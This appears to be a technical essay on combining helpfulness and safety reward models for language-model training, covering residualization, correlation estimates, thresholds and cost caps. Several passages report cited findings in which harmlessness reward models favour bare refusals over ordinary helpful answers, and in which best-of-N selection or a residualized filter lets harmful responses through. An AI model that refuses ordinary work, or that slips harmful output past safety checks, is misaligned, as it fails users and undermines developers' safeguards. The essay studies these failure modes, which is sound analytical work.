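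Enke and Zimmermann measured how much people ignore repetition in the signals they receive, on a scale from 0 (allowing fully for it) to 1 (ignoring it). The median participant scored 0.68 with correlated signals and 0.05 with independent ones. Raising the stakes hardly helped (the median was 0.65), but in a simpler version of the task the median fell to zero.

This shows people failing to correct for correlation, but it does not by itself support residualizing. The right correction in such a task depends on how the second source produced its report, which the correlation between the two sources over many reports is not enough to determine. Suppose one source reports 10, and a second reports 15, which it got by averaging the first source's 10 with a fresh reading. Averaging the two reports gives 12.5. Someone who knows how the second source works can recover the fresh reading, 2 × 15 − 10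 = 20, and average that with 10 to get 15.

The analogy also assumes that both signals are evidence about the same unknown fact, so repeating that evidence adds no information. Helpfulness and safety may instead be separate goals, each valuable in itself.

### Two goods that vary together

Suppose that h measures only helpfulness and s measures only safety, and that the two are correlated because well-informed answers tend to be both helpful and safe. If a point of safety is worth w_s, that value doesn't depend on whether helpful answers are usually safe, so the plain weighted sum is right at any correlation and counts nothing twice. Residualizing s against h would remove real differences in how much harm the answers do. With unit variances, equal weights and a correlation of 0.8, it would cut the effective weight on helpfulness from 1 to 0.2.

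Multi-attribute utility theory deals with this kind of choice. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of a standard book, set out when a decision-maker may score options on each objective separately and then combine the scores. The central condition is preferential independence, which means that how someone ranks options on one criterion doesn't depend on how the options do on the others. Because this condition concerns what the person wants, a correlation between criteria among the available options doesn't show that it fails.

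*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, gives one example where adding scores fails even without correlation, and another where the scores are correlated but can still be added. In the first, the pleasure of eating a trifle, a layered dessert, depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge. Adding up the amounts will therefore misrank trifles, even if the amounts are statistically unrelated from one trifle to the next. In the second, a drug company scores new compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need. Serious, widespread diseases are also large markets, so the scores rise together, which looks like double-counting.

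The manual's test is whether the drug company would prefer compound A to compound B if A met a greater medical need but the two had the same cost and expected earnings and were otherwise alike. If so, the company values medical need beyond the money it brings in, and both criteria belong in the sum. A company that sells only generic drugs might have no preference, and for that company, adding medical need would count the money twice. The manual concludes that nobody can judge whether correlated criteria are double-counting without knowing the organization's values.

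British Treasury guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives slightly different advice, telling analysts to keep correlated criteria unless there is a clear causal link between them. The drug example suggests that even a causal link isn't enough reason to drop one. A compound may sell well because it treats a neglected disease, and the company can still value the treatment and the sales separately. Likewise, explaining the toxin makes the rice answer more helpful by making it safer, and a developer may want to reward both helpfulness and safety.

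The manual's question is whether the safer of two answers is better when they are equally helpful and differ only in safety. Almost any developer would say yes. This shows that safety has value of its own, but not that the two scores measure helpfulness and safety cleanly.

A plain sum can still be wrong for two separate goods if preferential independence fails. For example, more detail improves an answer about cooking rice but makes an answer about poisoning someone worse. In such cases the manual suggests merging the two criteria into one or rejecting every option below a minimum standard, and subtracting a regression line does neither. In Dyer and Smith's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence is enough to justify an additive score. Dyer agrees that it is, but adds a qualification for cases where analysts define each attribute's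 scale independently. The scales of separately trained reward models are also set independently.

Negative correlation also has a different meaning when the scores measure two separate goods, because the cancellation is how their sum weighs one against the other. If a response gains two points of helpfulness by doing two points of harm, an equally weighted sum should stay the same. Bai, Liu and colleagues count negative correlation as a loss because adding negatively correlated rewards can cancel out useful variation, and their formula gives a correlation of −0.8 the same score as 0.8.

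### Overlap built into the ratings

In the third model, the double-counting comes from what the raters did. Suppose that the people who judged helpfulness also marked answers down for being harmful, so that half of every safety difference found its way into their scores:

h = H + 0.5·S and s = S.

In this example, true helpfulness H and true safety S are independent and have unit variance, and the developer wants them to count equally. The plain sum of the two scores is H + 1.5·S, so safety counts 50% too much. All four steps of the argument seem to hold. The scores have a correlation of 0.45, and safety enters the sum twice, which the developer did not intend.

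The slope of s on h is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, so residualizing the safety score gives

0.6·h + s = 0.6·H + 1.3·S.

After residualization, safety counts 2.17 times as much as helpfulness. This makes a real case of double-counting worse, because the extra safety is in the helpfulness score, and the subtraction reduces the weight on that score without changing the weight on the safety score. Subtracting 0.5·s from h instead makes the combined reward H + S, as intended.

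Residualizing the safety score is exactly right in the reverse case. Safety raters might mark down refusals for being unhelpful, so that h = H and s = S + 0.5·H. The slope of s on h is then 0.5, the residual is S, and the total is H + S. A developer can't identify this case from the correlation alone, because it is 0.45, as before, and could also be 0.45 if the scores accurately measured two goods that happened to vary together.

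| Source of the 0.45 correlation | Plain sum | Subtract from s what h predicts | Subtract from h what s predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness raters also penalize harm | 1.50 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Safety raters also reward help | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Separate goods that vary together | 1.00 | 1.81 | 0.55 |

Each number is the weight on true safety per unit of weight on true helpfulness. The developer wants this to be 1, and each method achieves that in one row.

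The right-hand column reaches 1.00 in the top row only because H and S are independent there. If true helpfulness and true safety had a correlation of 0.3, the regression of h on s would have a slope of 0.8. The regression can't separate the 0.5 that the raters added, which should be subtracted, from the 0.3 that comes from the true correlation, which should stay. It would remove both, leaving safety with a weight of 0.7.

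The rewards can also overlap without being correlated. If true helpfulness and true safety have a correlation of −0.5, as they might on risky requests, the raters' habit of penalizing harm cancels it, and h and s are uncorrelated. The slope is then zero, so residualizing changes nothing, and a check for correlated rewards would miss the overlap even though the plain sum still gives safety a weight of 1.5.

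### What the weights were meant to weigh

Double-counting is influence beyond what the developer intended, so any claim of double-counting depends on what that intention was. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three things that a set of reward weights could describe, each of which implies a different total when the rewards are correlated.

The weights may apply to the original scores, in which case correlation calls for no correction.

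The weights can also be read as applying to the decorrelated components that whitening produces, which stay as close as possible to the original rewards. Olaleye and colleagues adopt this reading because it fits the intuition that a small weight on length should stay small even when length correlates with accuracy.

Under the remaining interpretation, each weight specifies the intended covariance between the total and that reward. Olaleye and colleagues mention this interpretation but do not pursue it.

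Suppose both scores have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5. These are the effective weights on h and s:

| What the weights describe | Chosen weights: h 1, s 0.5 | Chosen weights: h 0.5, s 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Decorrelated components | 0.97 and 0.26 | 0.26 and 0.97 |
| Covariance with the total | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| For comparison, s residualized | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

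The safety score's weight of zero in the covariance row is correct, because a total equal to h already has the covariances the developer asked for, 1 with h and 0.5 with s. With that weight, training would ignore any difference in safety between two equally helpful responses.

Whitening and the covariance reading both shift the balance toward whichever score already had the larger weight, while residualizing always reduces helpfulness's weight. If a developer gives safety the smaller weight and worries that correlation inflates it, residualizing would do the opposite of what they want, raising safety from half the weight of helpfulness to two-thirds. With equal weights and unit variances, whitening and the covariance reading don't change the ranking, but residualizing still does.

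For safety, the weights are most naturally read as applying to the original scores. On the other readings, the value of a point of safety depends on which responses are in the sample. Adding a batch of unrelated prompts could change the correlation and reverse the ranking of two answers, although neither had become more helpful or more dangerous. The *CorrGRPO* experiment suggests that the correlation can also drift during training. The intuition about length is easier to accept because developers seldom want length for its own sake, as they do safety.

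Choosing weights requires care with units, even when the weights apply to the original scores. The Treasury guidance advises against basing weights on importance alone, because it rescales each criterion so that the best option scores 100 and the worst 0, however small the difference between them. If all the cars a family is considering are about equally safe, safety should get little weight, however much the family cares about it. GDPO stretches small differences in much the same way but doesn't lower the weight to match.

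### How to tell the cases apart

We can't tell which model applies from h and s alone, however much data we have. The two noisy measures from earlier each have a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 1. If quality has a variance of 1, it explains 89% of the variance in their plain sum. But the scores would look the same if quality had a variance of only 0.75 and the other 0.25 of the shared variance came from an error common to both measures, in which case quality would explain 67%. They would also look the same if they measured two separate goods with a correlation of 0.8. When all the parts are normally distributed, any statistic computed from the two scores has the same expected value in all three cases.

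Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this for panels of judges. We can add a different amount to each response's true quality, and subtract that amount from every judge's error on that response, without changing the scores or the disagreement between judges. The scores therefore cannot separate quality from shared error without an outside measurement or a further assumption. The proof assumes that all the judges are trying to measure the same quality, but that quality can be anything, so the proof also covers several models scoring safety.

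An outside measurement has its own errors. If a developer treats a stronger judge's verdict as the truth, every mistake by that judge looks like a mistake shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that checks answers and a judge kept out of the panel. The developer computes each panel member's errors against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. The outside measures' own mistakes cancel on average in this covariance. In a simulation, this method came within 0.002 of the true value.

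Finding two such measures for safety would be hard. Two held-out judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic word problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to disagree about which answers were better. Judging harm is usually more like judging open-ended answers than judging arithmetic.

Collecting separate labels is a more direct way to tell the two cases apart. The developer takes a sample of responses and asks one group of people to rate how well each does the task, ignoring safety, and another group to rate how safe it is, ignoring usefulness. Regressing the task reward on both labels then estimates how much each contributes to it. In the example above, where helpfulness raters penalized harm, the coefficients are 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. When the two rewards measure separate goods, the coefficients are 1 and 0, however strongly the goods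 are correlated.

The labels have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose the task reward measures only helpfulness, true helpfulness and true safety have a correlation of 0.5, and the helpfulness labels contain random error with a variance of 0.25. The regression will then give safety a coefficient of 0.125, even though the task reward doesn't measure safety, because the accurate safety labels help predict the part of helpfulness that the noisy labels miss. Averaging several people's labels for each response would shrink this false coefficient.

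Edited pairs avoid that difficulty by changing only one attribute. For example, an editor could change the advice in the answer on storing rice from refrigerating it within an hour to leaving it out overnight, keeping the length, tone and detail the same. Both reward models then score both versions. If the safety score drops by 2 and the task reward drops by 1, the task reward contains half a point of safety for each point on the safety score. The average of this ratio over many pairs is the amount to subtract from h per point of safety score. Unlike a regression slope, it does not depend on whether helpful answers in the sample happened to be safe. Edits that change only helpfulness would show how much helpfulness the safety score contains.

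Scoring the edited pairs applies the manual's question about the two compounds to a reward model instead of a company. We also need to ask the developer about the pairs, because the scores show what each reward contains but not what the developer values. A task reward that falls when an answer becomes dangerous is double-counting safety only if the developer meant the safety weight to cover all of safety's value. If the developer thinks dangerous advice on storing rice is also unhelpful, and wants it to lose on both rewards, the overlap needs no correction.

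Some edits inevitably change both safety and informativeness. For example, deleting the explanation of the toxin makes the rice answer less safe and less informative, however the rest is worded. A few pairs like this are expected, but if editors can hardly ever change what one score measures without changing what the other measures, the two rewards are probably measuring the same quality, and the developer should average them.

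## How helpfulness and safety scores correlate in practice

Residualizing lowers the weight on helpfulness when the two scores rise together and raises it when they move in opposite directions, so its effect on a model depends on the measured correlation. Researchers have reported both positive and negative correlations. Much of the disagreement arises because some compared responses to one prompt, some pooled responses over many prompts, and others compared whole models.

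### Anthropic's comparisons from 2022

Bai and colleagues described helpfulness and harmlessness as "partially anti-correlated objectives", because avoiding harm often limits how much a model can help. Their reward models trained on only one of these goals did worse than chance on comparisons for the other. This suggests that the two scores are negatively correlated across responses to the same prompt, but accuracy alone doesn't give a correlation coefficient.

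The data collection method may have exaggerated the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers who provoked the model picked the more harmful reply each time, so the data contained many replies to avoid but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. A bare refusal could score near the top for harmlessness even if it was useless to the user.

When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

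### Reward models trained on one goal or both

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on the same data. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained each size with three random seeds on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, or both.

The helpfulness and harmlessness models scored the same pairs of responses, so we can calculate the minimum share of pairs on which they disagree. If one model is right on 99% of pairs and the other on 12%, they must prefer different responses on at least 87%.

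| Pairs of responses to | Harmlessness models right | Helpfulness models right | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, easy set) | 18% | 87% | 70% |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 6% | 91% | 86% |
| Questions that call for a refusal (XSTest) | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| Dangerous requests (RewardBench) | 96% | 0.2% | 96% |

Disagreement on 70% of pairs would mean a correlation of about −0.6 if the pairs were random and the scores normally distributed. But benchmark designers choose pairs with a clear right answer, often a refusal against full compliance, so the scores would probably disagree less often on responses sampled from one model. The first row is the most surprising because the harmlessness models preferred the worse response about four times in five, even though the instructions are ordinary.

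The mixed models, which were trained on both goals, often lost what the specialists had learned. When at least one specialist judged a pair correctly, the mixed models also did so an average of 62% of the time on safety tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. The figure was 96% on one set of ordinary instructions and 87% on refusals of offensive requests, but only about a quarter on several sets designed to catch answers that look helpful and miss the point. These percentages partly reflect how often the specialists disagree. When two specialists prefer different responses in a pair, one must be right, so if they disagree often, nearly every pair counts and the percentage is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy.

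To find the cause, Tanwar and Atanasova disabled neurons in the models. For each goal, they set to zero the 10% with the highest average activation on that goal's data. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on safety tasks by an average of about 12 points. Accuracy fell by 22 to 30 points on six tasks but rose by 25 and 27 points on the two where the right choice was to answer.

They interpret such rises as a sign that harmlessness neurons suppress helpfulness. A simpler explanation is that removing the neurons made the reward model's scores noisier. Noise moves accuracy toward chance, so it would raise accuracy on those two tasks, which started below chance at 12% and 6%. Removing the neurons also pulled the scores closer together, which fits this explanation.

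The neurons shared by both goals are better evidence of conflict. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random. In the mixed models, zeroing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2.

Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They recorded 1 if the two specialists' activations changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average was −0.50 on safety tasks and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, compared with 0.38 and 0.09 for random neurons. The two goals therefore pushed the mixed model in opposite directions on safety tasks, but there is little sign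 of this on helpfulness tasks.

All of this evidence comes from small models and one dataset, and the 2022 results suggest that the conflict would be weaker in larger models. Shared neurons also don't show how two scores correlate, because the same neuron can raise both scores or raise one and lower the other.

### Correlations between scores of responses

Some of the most direct figures come from benign questions. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports ratings of 11,892 answers from six models to 991 questions in two languages. Safety ratings had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.63 with practicality, 0.27 with completeness and 0.10 with correctness.

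All three correlations are positive, but their size depends on which quality serves as the task reward. For unit-variance scores with the same correlations and both weights set to 1, residualizing would cut the weight on practicality to 0.37 but the weight on correctness only to 0.90. Because the figures pool questions, languages and models, part of each correlation may come from some models, or answers to some questions, scoring well on everything.

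For riskier requests, a developer could calculate a within-prompt figure from existing datasets. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was less harmful. The share of pairs in which the same answer wins both judgments would measure how often helpfulness and harmlessness favor the same answer. The paper's correlation analysis instead compares types of harm, with a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, for example.

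Any correlation between helpfulness and safety scores would depend on which answers the dataset pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found that the answer marked as safer was unsafe in 82.2% of them, so most pairs compared two unsafe answers. In 49,388 pairs from Anthropic's data, the answer marked as worse was safe 87.2% of the time. A correlation among unsafe answers could easily differ from one among safe answers, and neither would apply to the choice between a dangerous answer and a refusal.

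Safe answers to risky prompts are often, but not always, unhelpful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) applied a classifier to the harmless conversations in a related dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023), and found 19% of them unhelpful. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 64 responses to each prompt. On safety prompts, over 30% of the responses got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and sampling more responses did not raise the best scores. Neither result is a correlation, which would also require knowing how helpful the unsafe answers were.

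Huang and colleagues add that helpfulness varied little on safety prompts. This makes the slope hard to estimate, because its denominator is the variance of helpfulness.

### Trade-offs between whole models

Comparisons between models show a much clearer conflict. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared tool-using models trained in several different ways. Across the training configurations, safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated, with an R² of 0.77 (a correlation of about −0.88). Huang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in chat models. Training on safety alone raised the share of harmless responses from 47% to 90% and lowered the helpfulness win rate from 50% to 36%. Training on helpfulness alone raised the win rate to 68% and lowered the harmless share to 30%.

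Figures like these can't supply the regression slope for individual responses, because a more cautious model may be less helpful on average even if each model's safest responses are also its most helpful. When the agents gathered information and then offered the user clear options without acting on them, their responses usually scored perfectly for safety and highly for helpfulness.

Training records can also show less conflict than comparisons between finished models. In *ORPG*, the gradients for usefulness and harmlessness had a positive average cosine similarity through most of training. A gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises a reward fastest, so a small step that raised one reward would usually have raised the other too. However, an average over many prompts can be positive even if the rewards conflict on the few dangerous ones.

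In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in two reward models. ArmoRM is a multi-head model, which produces several scores from the same internal features, while Skywork produces a single score. The directions all had positive cosines with one another, from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork.

These cosines are not correlations between scores. If u and v are the directions for two scores and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features across responses, the correlation is

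uᵀΣv / √( uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv ).

The correlation between the two scores equals the cosine of the angle between their directions when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but generally not otherwise. Even perpendicular directions can give strongly correlated scores if the features are correlated.

### Pooled and within-prompt slopes

When a developer pools responses to many prompts, the covariance of the scores has two parts:

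Cov(h, s) = average within-prompt covariance + covariance of the prompt averages.

Suppose that on every prompt the helpfulness and safety scores each have unit variance, and their covariance is −0.5. Suppose also that dangerous prompts tend to get lower averages on both scores, and that the prompt averages have unit variance and a covariance of 0.8. The pooled covariance is then 0.3 and each pooled variance is 2, so the pooled slope is 0.15. If both scores start with a weight of 1, residualizing with the pooled slope lowers the weight on helpfulness to 0.85, while using the within-prompt slope of −0.5 raises it to 1.5.

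Prompt averages are an especially poor guide because the usual training of reward models doesn't determine them. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so two separately trained reward models could have almost any covariance between their prompt averages.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to select the highest-scoring 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of a separate batch of responses to the same prompt, which preserved every within-prompt ranking. Selecting with the adjusted scores gave worse responses for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. In another experiment, the reward model with the best within-prompt accuracy selected a lower-rated set than one that had also learned to match the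 prompts' average ratings. They studied only helpfulness scores, but shifting all of a prompt's safety scores can change a pooled selection in the same way.

The right slope therefore depends on the use. Someone filtering a dataset across prompts needs meaningful prompt averages. Best-of-N and GRPO compare responses to one prompt, so their slope should leave the averages out:

b = Σ (h_ij − h̄_i)(s_ij − s̄_i) / Σ (h_ij − h̄_i)²,

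where i is the prompt, j is the response, h̄_i and s̄_i are the prompt's average scores, and the sums run over all responses.

### One slope for benign and harmful prompts

Even a within-prompt slope averages over different kinds of prompts. Suppose that 80% of prompts are benign, with a correlation of 0.4 between helpfulness and safety, and 20% are harmful, with a correlation of −0.8. These numbers are invented. If both scores have an average of zero and unit variance on each kind of prompt, the overall correlation is

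0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.16.

A correlation of 0.16 describes neither benign nor harmful prompts. If scores are normally distributed, it means that the two rewards rank a random pair of responses in the same order 55% of the time, but the true figures would be 63% on benign prompts and 20% on harmful ones.

Subtracting 0.16·h from the safety score removes its overall correlation with helpfulness, but the correlation is still 0.25 on benign prompts and becomes −0.85 on harmful ones. A developer might therefore fit a separate slope for each kind of prompt, which removes the correlation within both. The table shows the results with both weights set to 1.

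| Slope subtracted | Weight on h, benign | Weight on h, harmful | Total's correlation with s, benign | Total's correlation with s, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 0.16 on all prompts | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 on benign, −0.8 on harmful | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.91 | −0.38 |

Using separate slopes raises the weight on helpfulness to 1.8 on harmful prompts, where helpfulness is most dangerous. The total then correlates negatively with safety on those prompts, so training would tend to favor the more harmful responses. With equal weights and unit variances, this happens whenever the correlation between helpfulness and safety scores is below about −0.62. The single slope of 0.16 avoids the problem only because it has the wrong sign for harmful prompts.

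Two kinds of prompts may also be too few. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark that ranks reward models on many separate tasks, found similar rankings across most helpfulness tasks, but the rankings on harmlessness tasks depended heavily on the topic. A reward model that judges one type of harm well may judge another badly, so a slope estimated from privacy requests, for example, might not apply to requests about drugs.

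### How a slope goes out of date

If developers measure the slope of safety scores on helpfulness scores before training, they are using responses that training is meant to change. When Dai and colleagues trained a model over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. A slope measured on the first model's responses would mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless answers, but few answers were still harmful by the end.

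To see how much this can matter, suppose a model gives three kinds of response to harmful requests, each with fixed scores, and both weights are 1.

| Response | h | s | Share before training | Share after training | Total with old slope | Total with new slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 4 | 1 | 50% | 5% | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 5 | 40% | 45% | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 3 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 11.9 | 9.0 |

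The slope of safety scores on helpfulness scores is −1.29 before training and −0.33 afterwards. When the safety reward is residualized using the slope from before training, harmful compliance gets a combined reward 2.9 points higher than a bare refusal. With the slope from after training, the two score the same. If the two rewards are simply added without residualizing, the refusal scores one point higher.

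Improving helpfulness and safety scores doesn't necessarily change the slope between them. If the two scores were jointly normal on each prompt, the optimal solution to the KL-penalized objective would shift their averages and leave their covariance unchanged. However, in the data that Dai and colleagues plotted, the cost model separated responses into a safe cluster and an unsafe one, and training that nearly empties one cluster can change the slope substantially.

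For the two coding rewards in *CorrGRPO*, whose correlation rose during training, we can estimate the size of the drift. A program can pass its tests only if it runs, so if a share p of programs run and a share q pass, the correlation between the two rewards is

√( q(1 − p) / ( p(1 − q) ) ).

If p stayed at 0.9, the increase in the pass rate from 0.36 to 0.54 would raise the correlation from 0.25 to 0.36.

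The mix of prompts can also change. Bai and colleagues found that many of their early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure, and they partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues instead added prompts from people trying to provoke the model. In the earlier example, raising the share of harmful prompts from 20% to 40% would lower the overall correlation from 0.16 to −0.08, even if neither kind of prompt changed.

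A developer could re-estimate the slope by sampling several new responses to each prompt from the current model, scoring them with both reward models, and applying the within-prompt formula. GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, so this adds little computation. But a single group is too small for a reliable estimate. With unit variances, the standard error of the slope is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/d), where ρ is the correlation and d is the number of responses minus the number of prompts. For a correlation of 0.16, that is about 0.4 with eight responses to one prompt and 0.02 with eight responses to each of 500 prompts.

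The reward models must also still score the new responses accurately. Bai and colleagues found that their latest reward model matched human preferences in 74% of comparisons between responses from their early models, but only 67% of comparisons between responses from their newest models. The newest models' harmlessness scores had also risen to the upper end of the range in the original comparisons, where there was little training data.

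Retraining the reward models is the expensive part. In each round, Dai and colleagues generated new responses, paid people to label them, and trained both reward models again. Since each new model has its own scale, the old slope can't be reused.

Updating the slope also changes the training objective. In the example with three kinds of response, the new slope reduces the weight on helpfulness from 2.29 to 1.33, although the developer never decided that helpfulness should matter less. Olaleye and colleagues and the LongCat-Flash researchers use running estimates of the correlations during training, but neither group tested them on safety rewards.

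## Combining by thresholds, products and constraints

A weighted sum lets enough helpfulness make up for any amount of harm. Some developers avoid this by using the safety score as a filter, a limit or a multiplier instead of adding it. These rules depend on the level of the safety score, such as whether it is above 0.15 or below zero. In a sum, residualizing shifts the weights, but it has further effects under these rules because it changes the score's level.

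### A threshold on the safety score

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on a family of open models from Meta, describes an early rule of this kind. Two reward models gave each response a safety score R_s and a helpfulness score R_h between 0 and 1, and training used only one of them:

reward = R_s, if the prompt carries a risk tag or R_s < 0.15

reward = R_h, otherwise.

The developers had tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe responses. After picking the score, they undid the sigmoid function that had mapped it to the range from 0 to 1, then standardized the result. They call the last step whitening, but it rescales a single score and doesn't decorrelate anything. The threshold acts as a gate, which the LongCat-Flash researchers also apply to secondary rewards.

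On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The other 45% would earn a reward for helpfulness alone if the prompt had no tag. Switching between scores can also reward a probably unsafe response more than a safe one. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 earns 0.05.

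Residualizing the safety score would change which responses pass. Suppose the slope of safety on helpfulness is −0.3 and the average helpfulness score is 0.5. The developer subtracts −0.3·(R_h − 0.5) from each safety score, which leaves the average safety score unchanged. A harmful response with a safety score of 0.05 and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets an adjusted safety score of 0.17, so it passes the threshold and its reward rises from 0.05 to 0.9. A less harmful but unhelpful response, with a safety score of 0.2 and a helpfulness score of 0.1, drops to 0.08 and fails.

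A filter's mistakes matter more when the system then picks the most helpful response that passed. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that this selection step can make even a very accurate filter fail. If 1% of sampled responses are harmful, pass the filter and have higher helpfulness scores than any safe response, the chance that best-of-N returns a harmful response is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. In their language-model experiments, failures rose with the number of samples because harmful responses became more likely to outrank all the safe ones.

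When the slope is negative, a residualized filter adds to the problem because the most helpful responses get the largest upward adjustment. The harmful responses it newly admits are therefore the ones most likely to be selected for their helpfulness scores. Wachi and colleagues propose limiting how strongly the final choice favors a few high-scoring responses. This reduces the damage from a faulty filter but can't remove the harmful responses that have already passed it.

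### A cap on average cost

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues scored harm as a cost c, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Comparisons alone don't give a reward model a meaningful zero, so they added loss terms based on annotators' labels of each response as safe or unsafe. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they capped the average:

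maximize average h, subject to average c + d ≤ 0,

where d is a margin that the developer chooses.

Training on the combined reward h − λ·c enforces the cap. The multiplier λ rises while the model's average cost is too high. Once the model meets the cap, λ falls, though never below zero, and training can concentrate on helpfulness. But because the cap applies to the average, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9.

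Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed values of the weight λ: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers against those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller gains than Safe RLHF.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, the best model under a cap on average cost is also the best model for h − λ·c at some fixed λ, so a weighted sum can produce the same model as a cap. Their proof includes the usual KL penalty. The seven weights may have missed the right value, since none lay between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Adjusting λ as the model changed may also have improved training.

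### What residualizing does to a cap

Suppose that more helpful responses tend to be more harmful, and that the slope of cost on helpfulness is 0.6. A response with c = 1 and h = 2 breaks a cap of 0. Its residual cost is

1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2,

so it now passes, although it is exactly as harmful as before.

The same thing happens with averages. Requiring the average of c − 0.6·h to be at most zero means requiring

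average c ≤ 0.6 × average h,

so the limit on harm rises with helpfulness. A model with an average cost of 1 and an average helpfulness of 1 has an average residual cost of 0.4, which breaks the cap. If training raises its average helpfulness to 2, the residual cost falls to −0.2 and the model meets the cap without becoming any less harmful. The multiplier then falls too, because it responds to the residual cost.

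The zero point of the helpfulness score also starts to matter, even though it is arbitrary. Adding ten to every helpfulness score would lower every residual cost by six. Subtracting the regression's intercept fixes this, but residuals from a regression with an intercept always average zero on the responses used to fit it. If those responses came from the starting model, that model would meet a cap of 0 on average residual cost before any training, even if all its responses were harmful.

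Adjusting the helpfulness score instead does much less damage. If the developer leaves the cost alone and replaces h with h − k·c, training maximizes h − (k + λ)·c. The multiplier λ still adjusts until the original cost meets the cap, so it settles k lower than before and the best model stays the same. But if k is larger than the multiplier the cap requires, λ stops at zero, and the model becomes safer than the cap requires and somewhat less helpful.

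### Guarantees on new prompts

A model that keeps its average cost under a cap on its training prompts may exceed the cap on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called HC-RLHF to address this. During training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay under the cap, which leaves a margin for error. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. The algorithm returns the model if this bound is within the cap and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The developer sets the acceptable chance of returning a model that exceeds the cap, which was 10% in the experiments.

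In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the cap. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is just within the guarantee. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials couldn't show whether the test would catch a model that broke the cap. In single runs with Llama 3.2-3B at five increasingly strict caps, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

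The extra caution didn't seem to make the Llama model less helpful. GPT-4 compared the HC-RLHF model's answers to 100 new prompts with those of a Safe RLHF model. It judged the HC-RLHF answer more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

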